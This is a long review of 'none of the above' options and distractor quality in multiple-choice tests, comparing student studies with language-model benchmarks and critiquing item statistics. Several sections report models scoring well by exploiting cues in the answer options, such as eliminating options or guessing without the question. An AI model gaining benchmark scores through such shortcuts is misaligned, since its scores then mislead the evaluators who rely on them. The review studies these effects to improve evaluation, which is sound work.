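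On RACE, a set of English reading exams, printing "none of the above" as an option hardly mattered for some models. When the correct answer was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave false answers to 10% of questions with or without the option, and Qwen3-32B to 50%. But printing the option cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 82% to 19%. A single figure for how well models reject a list of answers would hide this difference.

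The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.5% of the ordinary passage questions correctly and chose the printed "none of the above" option on 90% of those whose right answer was missing. If the questions with missing answers were typical of the rest, its *v* is about 0.94 or 0.95, well above DeepSeek-V3's on MMLU. But the model could check each option against a passage, and it also chose "none" on 18% of the questions that had a right answer.

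### Rewording NOTA and training for it

Tam and colleagues kept the questions and distractors fixed and changed only the words of the NOTA option. These are the scores when it was the key:

| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| None of the options is correct | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| No valid options | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
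| Answer not found | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

All three models did worst with "Answer not found", perhaps because it reads like an error message. Llama's score more than doubled between the worst wording and the best, so its choices depended on the phrase as well as on the three distractors. Yet no wording came close to restoring the ordinary score, which for GPT-4o mini was 0.89. (Gemini's 0.32 for "none of the above" is also well below the 0.50 it scored in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

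They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on ordinary questions, questions where NOTA was the correct answer, and questions where NOTA was a wrong option. The model wrote its own reasoning for the training examples. In one version of the training it imitated correct replies, and in another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of correct and incorrect replies. They trained a comparison model only on questions without NOTA.

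| MMLU questions | Trained without NOTA | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| NOTA as key | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| NOTA as distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

(The paper's text gives 52.3% for imitation with NOTA as the key, but that is the average of the two NOTA formats.)

DPO doubled the model's score when NOTA was the correct answer but didn't change its score on ordinary questions, so the model seems to have learned little about the subjects. Its score also fell nine points when NOTA was a distractor. Tam and colleagues read the model's replies from before DPO and found that it avoided NOTA, which had helped it when NOTA was wrong.

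The average of the two NOTA scores rose from 46% to 56%, which could reflect either better judgement or a change in willingness to choose NOTA. In the threshold model, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the same average from 0.59 to 0.74 with no change in what the person knows.

Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, suggest that greater willingness to choose NOTA is the more likely explanation. The comparison model scored 31.3% on the ordinary questions and the DPO model 29.8%, so by the know-or-guess formula they knew only 8% and 6% of the answers, respectively. When NOTA was the key, the comparison model scored 18.2%, so it chose NOTA on at most 20% of the questions it was guessing at. The DPO model scored 38.9%, so even if it chose NOTA on every question it knew, it must have chosen it on at least 35% of the rest. When NOTA was a distractor, the DPO model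 scored 30.0% and the comparison model 39.0%.

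## Studies of how much work the wrong options do

When NOTA is the correct answer, a test-taker has to reject every listed option, which is harder when the options are more tempting. On many real exams, about half of the wrong options tempt almost nobody.

### Distractors that function

Test analysts usually say that a distractor (a wrong option) functions if at least 5% of test-takers choose it and weak test-takers choose it more often than strong ones. Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018), in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, illustrate this with an item whose distractors, A, B and C, drew 7%, 12% and 3% of the students. Only A functions under this definition. Too few students chose C, and those who chose B scored slightly above average on the whole exam (the correlation between choosing B and the total score was 0.05). On a hard item, though, most of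 the class may be wrong, so students who chose a distractor can be above average and still weaker than those who chose the right answer. A more lenient definition therefore leaves out students who chose a different wrong option. The correlation for B then becomes −0.15, so B functions too. In the exam itself, which 848 psychology students in Turin took, 68.5% of the 635 distractors functioned under the usual definition and 73.2% under the more lenient one.

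Medical exams often have less effective distractors. *Quality of multiple-choice questions in medical internship qualification examination* (Belay, Sendekie and Eyowas, 2022) found that items in an exam at an Ethiopian university had an average of 1.8 functioning distractors out of three or four. On 15% of the items, none functioned. Only 44 students took the exam, and the researchers applied only the 5% test, so a distractor counted as functioning if at least three students chose it.

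Larger samples give similar results. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* reports 1.82 functioning distractors per item across 480 medical items with four distractors each. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, applied both tests to 514 items from nursing exams in Hong Kong. No distractor functioned on 12.3% of the items, and only one did on another 34.8%. The highest failure rate comes from *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, where 68.3% of the 2,948 distractors were each chosen by fewer than 5% of candidates, and 196 were chosen by nobody.

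Careful writers can do much better. Chauhan, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index*, gave 400 medical graduates in India a test by four experienced academics, and 84% of its 600 distractors functioned. Items with three functioning distractors had an average *D* of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for items with one. (A sentence in the article's results reverses this, but the table and the conclusions agree with each other.)

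Some distractors fail only because the item is easy. If 90% of students answer correctly, at most two distractors can reach 5%. *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* (Chen, Harman and colleagues, 2023) therefore also used a sliding threshold of 0.1 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of students who answer correctly. This threshold is 5% for an item with a *p* of 0.5 and 1% for an item with a *p* of 0.9. The study analysed two American exams for anaesthesiologists in specialist training. In the critical care exam, 51% of the distractors failed with the fixed threshold and 36% with the sliding one. In the exam on the care of children, the figures were 63% and 45%.

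### Three options instead of four or five

If one distractor in every item does nothing, removing it should do no harm. Michael Rodriguez tested this in a 2005 meta-analysis of 27 articles from 80 years of research. According to the summary in Rodriguez (2014), *Distractor functioning in modified items*, cutting the options from five or four to three made little or no difference on average to difficulty, discrimination or reliability. Rodriguez recommended three options in most settings. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) also quotes a practical reason, that writers usually can't come up with more than three good options. According to *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-choice Test Item?*, Haladyna and Downing had similarly found that items in three testing programmes seldom had more than three useful options.

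Only seven of the 56 studies in the 2005 meta-analysis concerned professional exams, so Chen and colleagues tested the change from four options to three on their board's two anaesthesiology exams. Candidates in 2019 answered questions with four options, and candidates in 2020 answered the same questions with three. The board removed a distractor that nobody had chosen in 2019, or, if every distractor had been chosen, a committee picked the weakest one to remove.

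Blind guesses succeed more often with three options, so under the know-or-guess model the average score should rise from 65.7% to 69.5% in critical care and from 71.8% to 74.9% in the children's exam. The actual averages were 67.7% and 71.7%. Unless the 2020 class was weaker, guessers can't have been seriously considering the fourth option, or removing it would have helped them more. Reliability hardly changed in critical care (0.75 to 0.74) and rose slightly in the children's exam (0.62 to 0.67).

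In *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, Al-lawama and Kumwenda (2023) randomly assigned medical students in Jordan to two versions of a 50-question test, which removes the problem of different classes. One version had five options per question. For the other, two teachers had removed the two least attractive distractors from each question. Reliability was 0.89 with three options and 0.81 with five, and the average *D* was 0.53 with three and 0.45 with five. Neither difference was significant, and only 53 of the 84 students finished the test, which they took online without supervision. The clearest gain was in time, as students needed about 40 seconds per question with three options and 55 with five.

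### NOTA as a replacement for a weak distractor

Chen and colleagues report that their question writers were very pleased not to need a third distractor, which usually takes far longer to write than the other two. A teacher whose exam questions must have four options still needs one, and "none of the above" (NOTA) fits almost any stem. In the Turin exam, 42 of 164 items had NOTA, and most of those asked students only to recall a definition, a rule or a formula. Testa and colleagues expected such questions to have fewer common mistakes that could be used as distractors than calculation questions do, which may be why the writers used NOTA.

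Replacing a weak distractor with NOTA seems harmless, since discrimination in the McMaster exams fell only when NOTA replaced a good distractor. Leaving the weak distractor out is also harmless, and it saves reading time. NOTA can also look better in an item analysis than it is. If students choose it as readily as they did in Klapproth's experiment, it easily passes the 5% test, but it functions as a distractor only if the students who choose it are weaker than the rest.

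Weak distractors matter for a second reason, which is that they hide the effect of NOTA as the key. Take the patchy-knowledge model with a student who can classify half of the options (*c* = 0.5), and assume that every student rejects a dead distractor at once:

| Functioning distractors, out of three | Ordinary | NOTA as key | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
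| 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The student knows the same amount in every row, but the drop is twice as large when all three distractors function as when only one does. An experimenter who uses ordinary classroom questions, with fewer than two functioning distractors each, will therefore find a smaller effect than one who uses better questions. Comparing the students' loss in one experiment with the language models' loss in another is risky because the two groups answered different questions, and the students' questions may have had fewer functioning distractors.

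### Answering without the question

Researchers can hide the question from a language model, as Cocchieri and colleagues did, so that any score above chance must come from the options. They could hardly run this check on a class of students.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models of the time the answer options without the question. In 11 of 12 cases, the model did significantly better than it could have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The researchers suspected that right answers sometimes differ in style from wrong ones, for example because different people or programs wrote them.

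*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* describes a stronger test, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained to find the right answer from the options alone. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. After correction for guessing, it could pick out the right answer on 19% of MMLU questions and 34% of MMLU-Pro questions. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, which made blind guessing harder but the right answer easier to spot. On a version of MMLU whose questions and options all came from a language model, the score was 61%.

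These scores show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use all of it. Without the training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options. A model also has less need for these cues when it is given the question.

Newer models do well on this test without special training, and not always for bad reasons. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the grade-school science questions in ARC from the options alone. Step-by-step reasoning improved scores in 27 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when it was left out.

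The researchers then read 180 pieces of reasoning from three of the models. Some relied on superficial cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it got the answer right and 9% of the time if it got the answer wrong. A student who could work out an exam question from its four options would presumably know something about the subject.

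One item shows how a writer can remove a superficial cue. The question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly chose the engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. Item-writing guides tell teachers to keep options similar in content, and doing so was enough to stop the shortcut from working on this item.

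*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that checks benchmarks for flaws, has three strong models answer each item without the question and uses their majority vote to decide whether the item contains a shortcut. Models score much higher than usual on the full versions of questions they can answer from the options alone, but slightly lower than usual on those flagged for shortcuts. Deleting every question that a model can answer from the options alone, whatever the reason for its success, would therefore remove many sound questions along with the flawed ones.

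Cues of this kind are another reason scores fall when NOTA replaces the key, because the cue is removed along with the right answer. A model that chose the car engine as the odd one out would have answered the ordinary form correctly without using any chemistry, but would have had no basis for choosing NOTA once the car engine was gone.

### Multiple choice compared with free answers

The most direct way to see what the options contribute is to ask the same questions without them. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) did this with 25 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared the formats on questions whose answers a program could check, such as numbers and formulas. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before they started reasoning.

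Lucky guesses can't explain a gap that large, since they would add only ten points for a model that answers 60% of the questions unaided. A model might also compute a slightly wrong answer and pick the nearest option, but the researchers saw this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. They think the models also eliminate options and pick up cues from the wording. Small models often did worse with options than without, apparently because the distractors misled them. Cocchieri and colleagues found the same for small models on medical questions.

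Raman and colleagues also separated the reasoning from the choice. The model first answered the question without seeing the options, then was shown them and matched its answer to one. For models that gave just a letter in this second step, multiple-choice scores were a good indicator of how well they answered without options. But reasoning models started to reason again once they were shown the options, so they could still eliminate wrong ones.

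To limit this, the researchers added NOTA in the second step, worded as "No other option is correct" because they had shuffled the options. NOTA replaced the right answer in one of every *k* questions, where *k* is the number of options, and a random distractor in the rest. A model that always chose NOTA would therefore score no better than chance. With this change, most reasoning models' scores fell by 10 to 20 points.

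Raman and colleagues treat the fall as a sign that elimination had raised the earlier scores. That may be partly right, but the average results of Tam and colleagues would give a loss of 14.5 points for the same mixture of questions, and models can miss NOTA for several other reasons. The figures for one model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, don't settle whether elimination explains the fall. It chose NOTA on 58% of the questions where NOTA was right, and 85% of its NOTA choices were correct, so it had no general bias towards NOTA. But the distractors for the mathematics and programming questions came from wrong answers that 60 other models had given. If a model makes a common mistake, its wrong answer will often be among the options and it will choose it, so some of the missed 42% may be errors in mathematics.

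(The published figures are also slightly inconsistent with the method. They include a 94% rate of correctly avoiding NOTA, and with NOTA right on a quarter of the questions, only 76% of the model's NOTA choices would then have been correct. To reach 85%, NOTA would have to be right on about 37% of the questions.)

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, both freely and from a list of options. The agreement between its multiple-choice marks and its success at producing the answer freely was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without the options. When a small second model marked the free answers by comparing them with the recorded ones, the agreement was 0.97.

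### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues found a way to make elimination harder without writing any new options. They call it answer pooling. With QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles, it works like this:

1. Take five questions about the same article, each with four options.
2. Put all 20 options into one list in random order.
3. Ask the model to match each question to one option, using no option more than once.
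4. Compare its score with its score on the same five questions asked separately.

The chance of guessing all five answers falls from one in 1,024 to one in 1,860,480. A model that can identify the right answer to a question should still find it in the longer list, as long as no other option there also answers that question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore interpret any drop in accuracy as the part of the ordinary score that came from eliminating wrong options. They had three models check for options that answered more than one question, and at least two of them flagged a possible case in 7.5% of the questions.

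The table shows six of the eleven models. For the last column, the researchers kept the five right answers but replaced all 15 wrong options with right answers to questions about other articles.

| Model | Asked separately | Pooled | Loss | Pooled with unrelated options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.03 | 0.985 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.916 | 0.873 | 0.04 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.14 | 0.903 |
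| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.766 | 0.562 | 0.20 | 0.859 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.15 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | 0.467 | 0.24 | 0.761 |

The strongest model lost 0.03 and the weakest 0.24. The ordinary format therefore made the models look more alike than they are, and it put GPT-OSS-120B ahead of Gemma 3 12B, which overtook it in the pooled version. (The models answered without extended reasoning, so all of these scores are lower than they could be.)

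With unrelated options, the loss disappeared and every model scored higher than on the separate questions. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that the long list and the matching task did not lower accuracy by themselves. The control doesn't quite prove this, because it also removed each question's own distractors. That made the task easier, and the gain could hide a small loss caused by the format. The format is unlikely to explain most of a 0.24 loss, though. The loss clearly depends on having plausible wrong options in the list.

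It is less certain that the "elimination credit" measures elimination, because a test-taker who never eliminates anything would also lose marks when given more options. In the threshold model from the section on laboratory studies, a person who picked the most convincing of four options was right 82% of the time. With 20 equally tempting options, the figure falls to 56%, because there are more wrong options that might seem more convincing than the right one. The drop would be smaller in a real pool, where most of the 20 options suit some other question better. Even so, a good deal of the credit probably comes from having to compare the right answer with only three others.

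The models' choices support this reading. On QuALITY, each model chose one of the four options written for the question between 82% and 97% of the time. When Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one of those four, it was right 90.2% of the time, almost the same as its 91.6% on separate questions. It lost accuracy by choosing options that belonged to other questions, which the ordinary format does not include.

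Wrong options are especially tempting when they come from the same text. On the RACE reading exams, five models averaged 0.891 on separate questions and 0.716 when the pool of options came from a single passage. The average rose to 0.775 when the pool mixed questions from different passages, recovering about a third of the drop. A teacher who struggles to find a third distractor could similarly borrow the right answer to another question on the same topic.

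### Distractors written for students' mistakes

The best distractors on a student's exam come from known misconceptions. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Bauer, 2026) gives an example. A short Python program checks whether a list has anything in it and whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so the first check fails, Python skips the second, and the program prints "safe". An empty list has no first item, so a beginner who thinks Python always carries out both checks will expect an error, which is one of the wrong options.

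A language model has not learned programming the way a beginner does, so it may not share the beginner's misconception. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, looked for shared mistakes in 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The largest model they tested, with 72 billion parameters, made 435 mistakes and the smallest made 1,781, but the largest model's wrong answers matched the students' most common one slightly more often.

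Liu and colleagues call the resemblance moderate, but it may be closer than that, because students don't all choose the same wrong answer either. For each model, the paper gives the average popularity of its wrong choices among students, relative to the most popular wrong answer. These averages suggest that the second most common wrong answer attracts about two thirds as many students as the first, and the third under a fifth as many. By this rough estimate, students who get a question wrong pick the most common wrong answer only a little over half the time, which is about as often as the models did.

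The resemblance depended on the model seeing the options together. When the researchers showed it only the question and measured how likely it was to write each option's text next, its preferred wrong answer matched the students' only 39% to 44% of the time. Perhaps students and models choose the same option because it compares best with the others on the list, whether or not they share a misconception about the subject.

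Newer models resembled students much less on a new test. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 questions on relative motion that had never been public. The test's designers had based it partly on interviews with students. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, 73%. The 267 first-year physics students averaged 62%.

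In nine cases, one of the models chose the same wrong option on a question at least 40% of the time, but that option was never the students' most common wrong answer. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat travels along it, and students must compare the drone's speed as seen from the boat and from a bridge. About 84% of the students answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times because it misread the direction of flight in the drawing, though it applied the physics correctly to that misreading. Turning on its reasoning mode barely helped. GPT-5.2 failed similarly on another question because the English translation used "comoving", a term with a special meaning in relativity. It chose the wrong answer 97% of the time, though 87% of students had answered the Italian original correctly. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", the model was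 right 80% of the time.

Most of these errors came from misreading pictures, so they don't contradict what Liu and colleagues found with text. But they show that a model can choose a distractor for reasons the test writer never considered. Tufino and colleagues also report that each model's errors were concentrated on one distractor, while the students' errors were spread over several. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because 30 answers from one model are more like 30 answers from one student than answers from a whole class.

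*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found that language models had moderate success at predicting which wrong answer students choose most often, but most of them did no better than chance at identifying the one students rarely choose. A teacher who asks a model to write distractors can therefore expect some good ones, but shouldn't rely on the model to identify the ones few students will choose.

One question in the physics test asked how a pendulum moves in free fall. The right answer, uniform circular motion, was among the options. In 12 of 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 concluded that the pendulum moves in a straight line, which was not an option, and chose parabolic motion as "the closest description". If NOTA had been added as a distractor, a model that kept to its straight-line answer would have chosen NOTA and still lost the mark.

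## Item statistics when the test-takers are models

A hard test can still be a good one if it ranks the people who take it correctly. Tam and colleagues make roughly this case for "none of the above" (NOTA) in tests of language models. Besides the scores of their 28 models, they report the average discrimination (*D*) and reliability (KR-20) of the MMLU questions, and they conclude that NOTA separates models better without harming the test:

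| MMLU subjects | *D*, ordinary | *D*, NOTA as distractor | *D*, NOTA as key | KR-20, ordinary | KR-20, NOTA as distractor | KR-20, NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.469 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Social sciences | 0.294 | 0.314 | 0.394 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Humanities | 0.305 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Other | 0.269 | 0.306 | 0.373 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

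Most experiments on students found no change in discrimination. Tam and colleagues cite Rich and Johanson's 1990 study as a precedent for the rise in discrimination, but the *D* values they quote from it are 0.584 for items without NOTA and 0.581 for items with it. By those figures, only reliability rose, from 0.828 to 0.865.

### Seven models at each end

With 28 models, the top and bottom 27% are only seven or eight models each, so one changed answer in either group moves a question's *D* by about 0.13. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces this noise, but it can't correct for an unusual set of models, because the two groups consist of mostly the same few models on every question.

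The published scores show how much this matters. Averaged over all questions, *D* is simply the gap between the mean scores of the two groups. On ordinary questions, the seven strongest models averaged 0.908 and the seven weakest 0.464, a gap of 0.44. With NOTA as the key, the seven highest scores averaged 0.550 and the seven lowest 0.154, a gap of 0.40. Across all 28 models, then, average *D* should have fallen slightly. The published values for ordinary questions are all too low to come from these 28 models, and may come from a smaller set. (The caption to the reliability figures mentions "over 20 LLMs".)

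Leaving out the three weakest models is enough to reverse the result:

| Models included | Average *D*, ordinary | Average *D*, NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| All except the three weakest | 0.27 | 0.32 |

At least two of those three may have scored badly for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Mistral 7B got 0.274, barely above chance, although Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured 0.59 on MMLU for a Mistral 7B model. The other is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes long reasoning, so the 1,024-token limit probably cut off many of its replies. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists formatting artefacts among the things that can change scores without any difference in the capability a benchmark is meant to measure.

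Even with a well-chosen set of models, *D* can rise just because the questions got harder. Item response theory, a family of statistical models of test answers, describes this with a curve for each question. In a common version, a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its slope, or how sharply success depends on ability. Take *a* = 1, a strong group one unit above average ability and a weak group one unit below. On a question that an average test-taker gets right 90% of the time, the groups score 0.96 and 0.77, so *D* is 0.19. If the average test-taker has a 50% chance, they score 0.73 and 0.27, and *D* is 0.46. The slope is the same, but in the first case both groups are near the ceiling.

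In this example, lowering the average from 74% to 35%, about the drop Tam and colleagues found, raises *D* from 0.37 to 0.43. That is more than the rise they report for the humanities and over half of the rise in the other subjects. To show that NOTA makes questions more discriminating in the useful sense, they would have to show that *a* goes up, but they report only *D*.

### Reliability and the range of ability

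KR-20 depends even more on who takes the test. On a test of 100 questions, each with a *p* of 0.7, the item variances add up to 21. KR-20 is 0.96 if the test-takers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.42 for the same questions if the standard deviation is 6 points.

The models that Tam and colleagues tested differ greatly in size, and their ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 19 points. With scores this spread out, almost any long test would look highly reliable. The three weakest models account for 60% of the variance. The seven strongest scored between 0.884 and 0.934, and if they were the only test-takers, a test of 100 equally hard questions would have a KR-20 below 0.3. Somebody choosing between two leading models needs a test that can separate those seven, and an overall reliability of 0.97 doesn't show that this one can.

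The declines in the table also matter more than their size suggests. In the humanities, KR-20 fell from 0.965 to 0.933 with NOTA as the key. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, cutting the test in half would lower KR-20 by about the same amount. Tam and colleagues describe this drop as modest but significant, and found no significant difference in the other three groups of subjects. However, their analysis treated the three formats as if each had covered different subjects. Comparing each subject's KR-20 across formats would have been more likely to detect a real decline, and the average KR-20 was lower with NOTA as the key in all four groups.

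This is also hard to reconcile with the rise in *D*. A wider gap between strong and weak models normally means a wider spread of scores, which should raise KR-20.

### Related models as test-takers

Language models can have far more in common than students who share a teacher. Of the 28 models, nine are from Google, five are versions of Meta's Llama and four are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) counts its eight recent models as only about five separate lines of training. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking one model the same question many times makes the measurement of that model less noisy but adds no new test-taker. In their simulations, the uncertainty about a question's slope and difficulty shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four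 times as many models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

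Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting distractor attracts many test-takers. How often students chose each wrong answer in the study by Liu and colleagues suggests that two students who both got a question wrong would choose the same answer very roughly 43% of the time. The models' 60% still looks high, though the comparison is loose because the questions were different. If accurate models increasingly fail in the same way, another leading model adds less information to a sample than another student adds to a class.

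### When a habit looks like ability

When NOTA is the key to every question, a model that readily chooses NOTA has an advantage on every question. Suppose 28 models know exactly the same amount, but half choose NOTA 60% of the time and half 10% of the time. Their mean score would be 0.35, as in the real experiment. On 100 questions, *D* would be about 0.5 and KR-20 about 0.97. Those values would normally indicate an excellent test, but this test would measure only willingness to choose NOTA.

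The real scores do reflect knowledge, since ordinary scores account for about three quarters of the variance in the NOTA scores. The remaining quarter is too large to be measurement error with so many questions. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B both scored 0.802 on ordinary questions, but when NOTA was the correct answer, Claude scored 0.206 and Gemma 0.385. Gemma may be better at rejecting wrong options, or just more likely to choose NOTA regardless of the question. Either difference would raise *D* and KR-20.

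KR-20 can't separate the two because it reflects anything that makes success on one question go with success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a related point about item response models, which assume that a test-taker's answers are independent given their ability. A model with no memory between questions can still violate this assumption, because two questions can depend on a second shared factor besides ability. Here the NOTA option could be that factor.

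Such habits affect ordinary benchmarks too. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Their method places models and questions on a map, with each model near the questions it does unexpectedly well on. One task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Its questions split into two clusters, 145 whose answer is "No" and 105 whose answer is "Yes", so some models were better at one answer than the other. The researchers estimated how much of each model's score came from which answers happened to be correct. Removing this contribution moved two models, whose scores differed by only 14 right answers, hundreds of places in opposite directions in the rankings.

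Those benchmarks at least vary the right answer. Such a habit affects scores most when NOTA is always correct, and including questions with NOTA as a distractor would limit the effect. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, offer another way to separate habit from ability. Their statistical model uses the probability a language model gives to every option. It estimates the language model's ability separately from its position preference and from how it responds when a question is too hard for it. They fitted it to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. A similar analysis of NOTA questions could include a preference for or against NOTA.

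### Discrimination changes with the models

Tam and colleagues found that discrimination on MMLU was highest in science and mathematics. Takayama and Shimizu found nearly the opposite when they fitted item response curves to the MMLU records of about 6,500 models from two public leaderboards. The average slope was 1.93 for high-school government and politics but 0.16 for high-school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions didn't separate the models at all.

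The questions were largely the same, but the models and conditions differed. Most of the leaderboard records give the probability of each option without any written working, and few models can do much mathematics that way. Tam's models reasoned step by step, which lets a strong model outperform others on calculations. Tam's category also includes sciences such as physics and biology, so the contrast isn't exact. The leaderboard models also differed by ancestry. When the researchers plotted estimated ability against average probability, many of the models derived from Mistral formed a separate band.

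Translating a question can also change its discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same school mathematics problems in several languages and found that the correlation between their discrimination in one language and in another averaged only 0.10. Noisy estimates would also produce a low correlation, so the true agreement may be higher. When the sample is small, the choice of models matters too. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used six models to decide which questions needed review, then repeated the analysis with three of the six. The two sets of decisions agreed on 66% to 95% of the questions, depending on the benchmark and on which three models were kept.

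A finding that NOTA raises *D* by 0.1 therefore describes only one set of models answering in one way. Student samples vary too, but a teacher can expect next year's class to resemble this year's, whereas next year's models will be stronger and may all answer nearly every ordinary question correctly.

### Stakes, practice and memory

A student's loss of marks is also hard to compare with a model's because the stakes can differ. The McMaster students were sitting a real exam, and a wrong choice could lower their grade. A model has no grade, and the penalties that Kim and Jung wrote into their prompts barely changed how often models chose an invalid option. Some student experiments also lacked real stakes, including Klapproth's, whose participants were unpaid volunteers.

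Students also learn during a test how often NOTA is correct, and this can change which answer they should choose. Suppose a student is torn between NOTA and one tempting option, and what they know about the subject favours NOTA by three to one. If NOTA is correct on a quarter of the questions, as often as any other option, they should choose it, because it has a 75% chance of being right. If they believe NOTA is correct on only one question in 20, its chance falls to 32% and they should choose the tempting option. A student would revise that belief after ten questions where NOTA was correct, but a model that sees each question in a fresh conversation can't.

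A model's expectations about NOTA must then come from its training or the prompt. Tam and colleagues found that only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions already included NOTA. If NOTA is rarely the correct answer in other published exams, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues believe, avoiding it works almost everywhere except in these experiments. Worked examples in the prompt can show that NOTA is sometimes right, but Wang and colleagues found that they don't help every model.

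The original question and its answer may also have been in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested for this by rewording questions to refer to their subject indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell from 0.615 to 0.545. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each dropped 14.6 points. Indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand, so the drop probably overstates the effect of memory.

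It isn't clear how memorisation should affect a model's answer to a NOTA question. A model that has memorised "Au" could look for it, find it missing and choose NOTA, like a student who recalls the answer before reading the options. Or it may only have learned to pick "Au" from a list, which doesn't help when "Au" has been removed. In both cases, memorisation can raise the score on the ordinary questions, which makes the drop on the NOTA versions look larger. The Mayo Clinic physicists had already published their 100 questions, so they shuffled the options to make new versions. This prevents a model from relying on a memorised letter, but not on the memorised text of the right answer.

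### What a fair comparison would need

People and models should answer the same questions, written for the experiment and never published. A subject expert should check that each question has one correct answer and that no other option is defensible once that answer is removed. The questions should rotate through the ordinary form and the two NOTA forms, as in the McMaster exams. If NOTA is the correct answer to one in four of the NOTA questions, neither group gains by always choosing it or always avoiding it.

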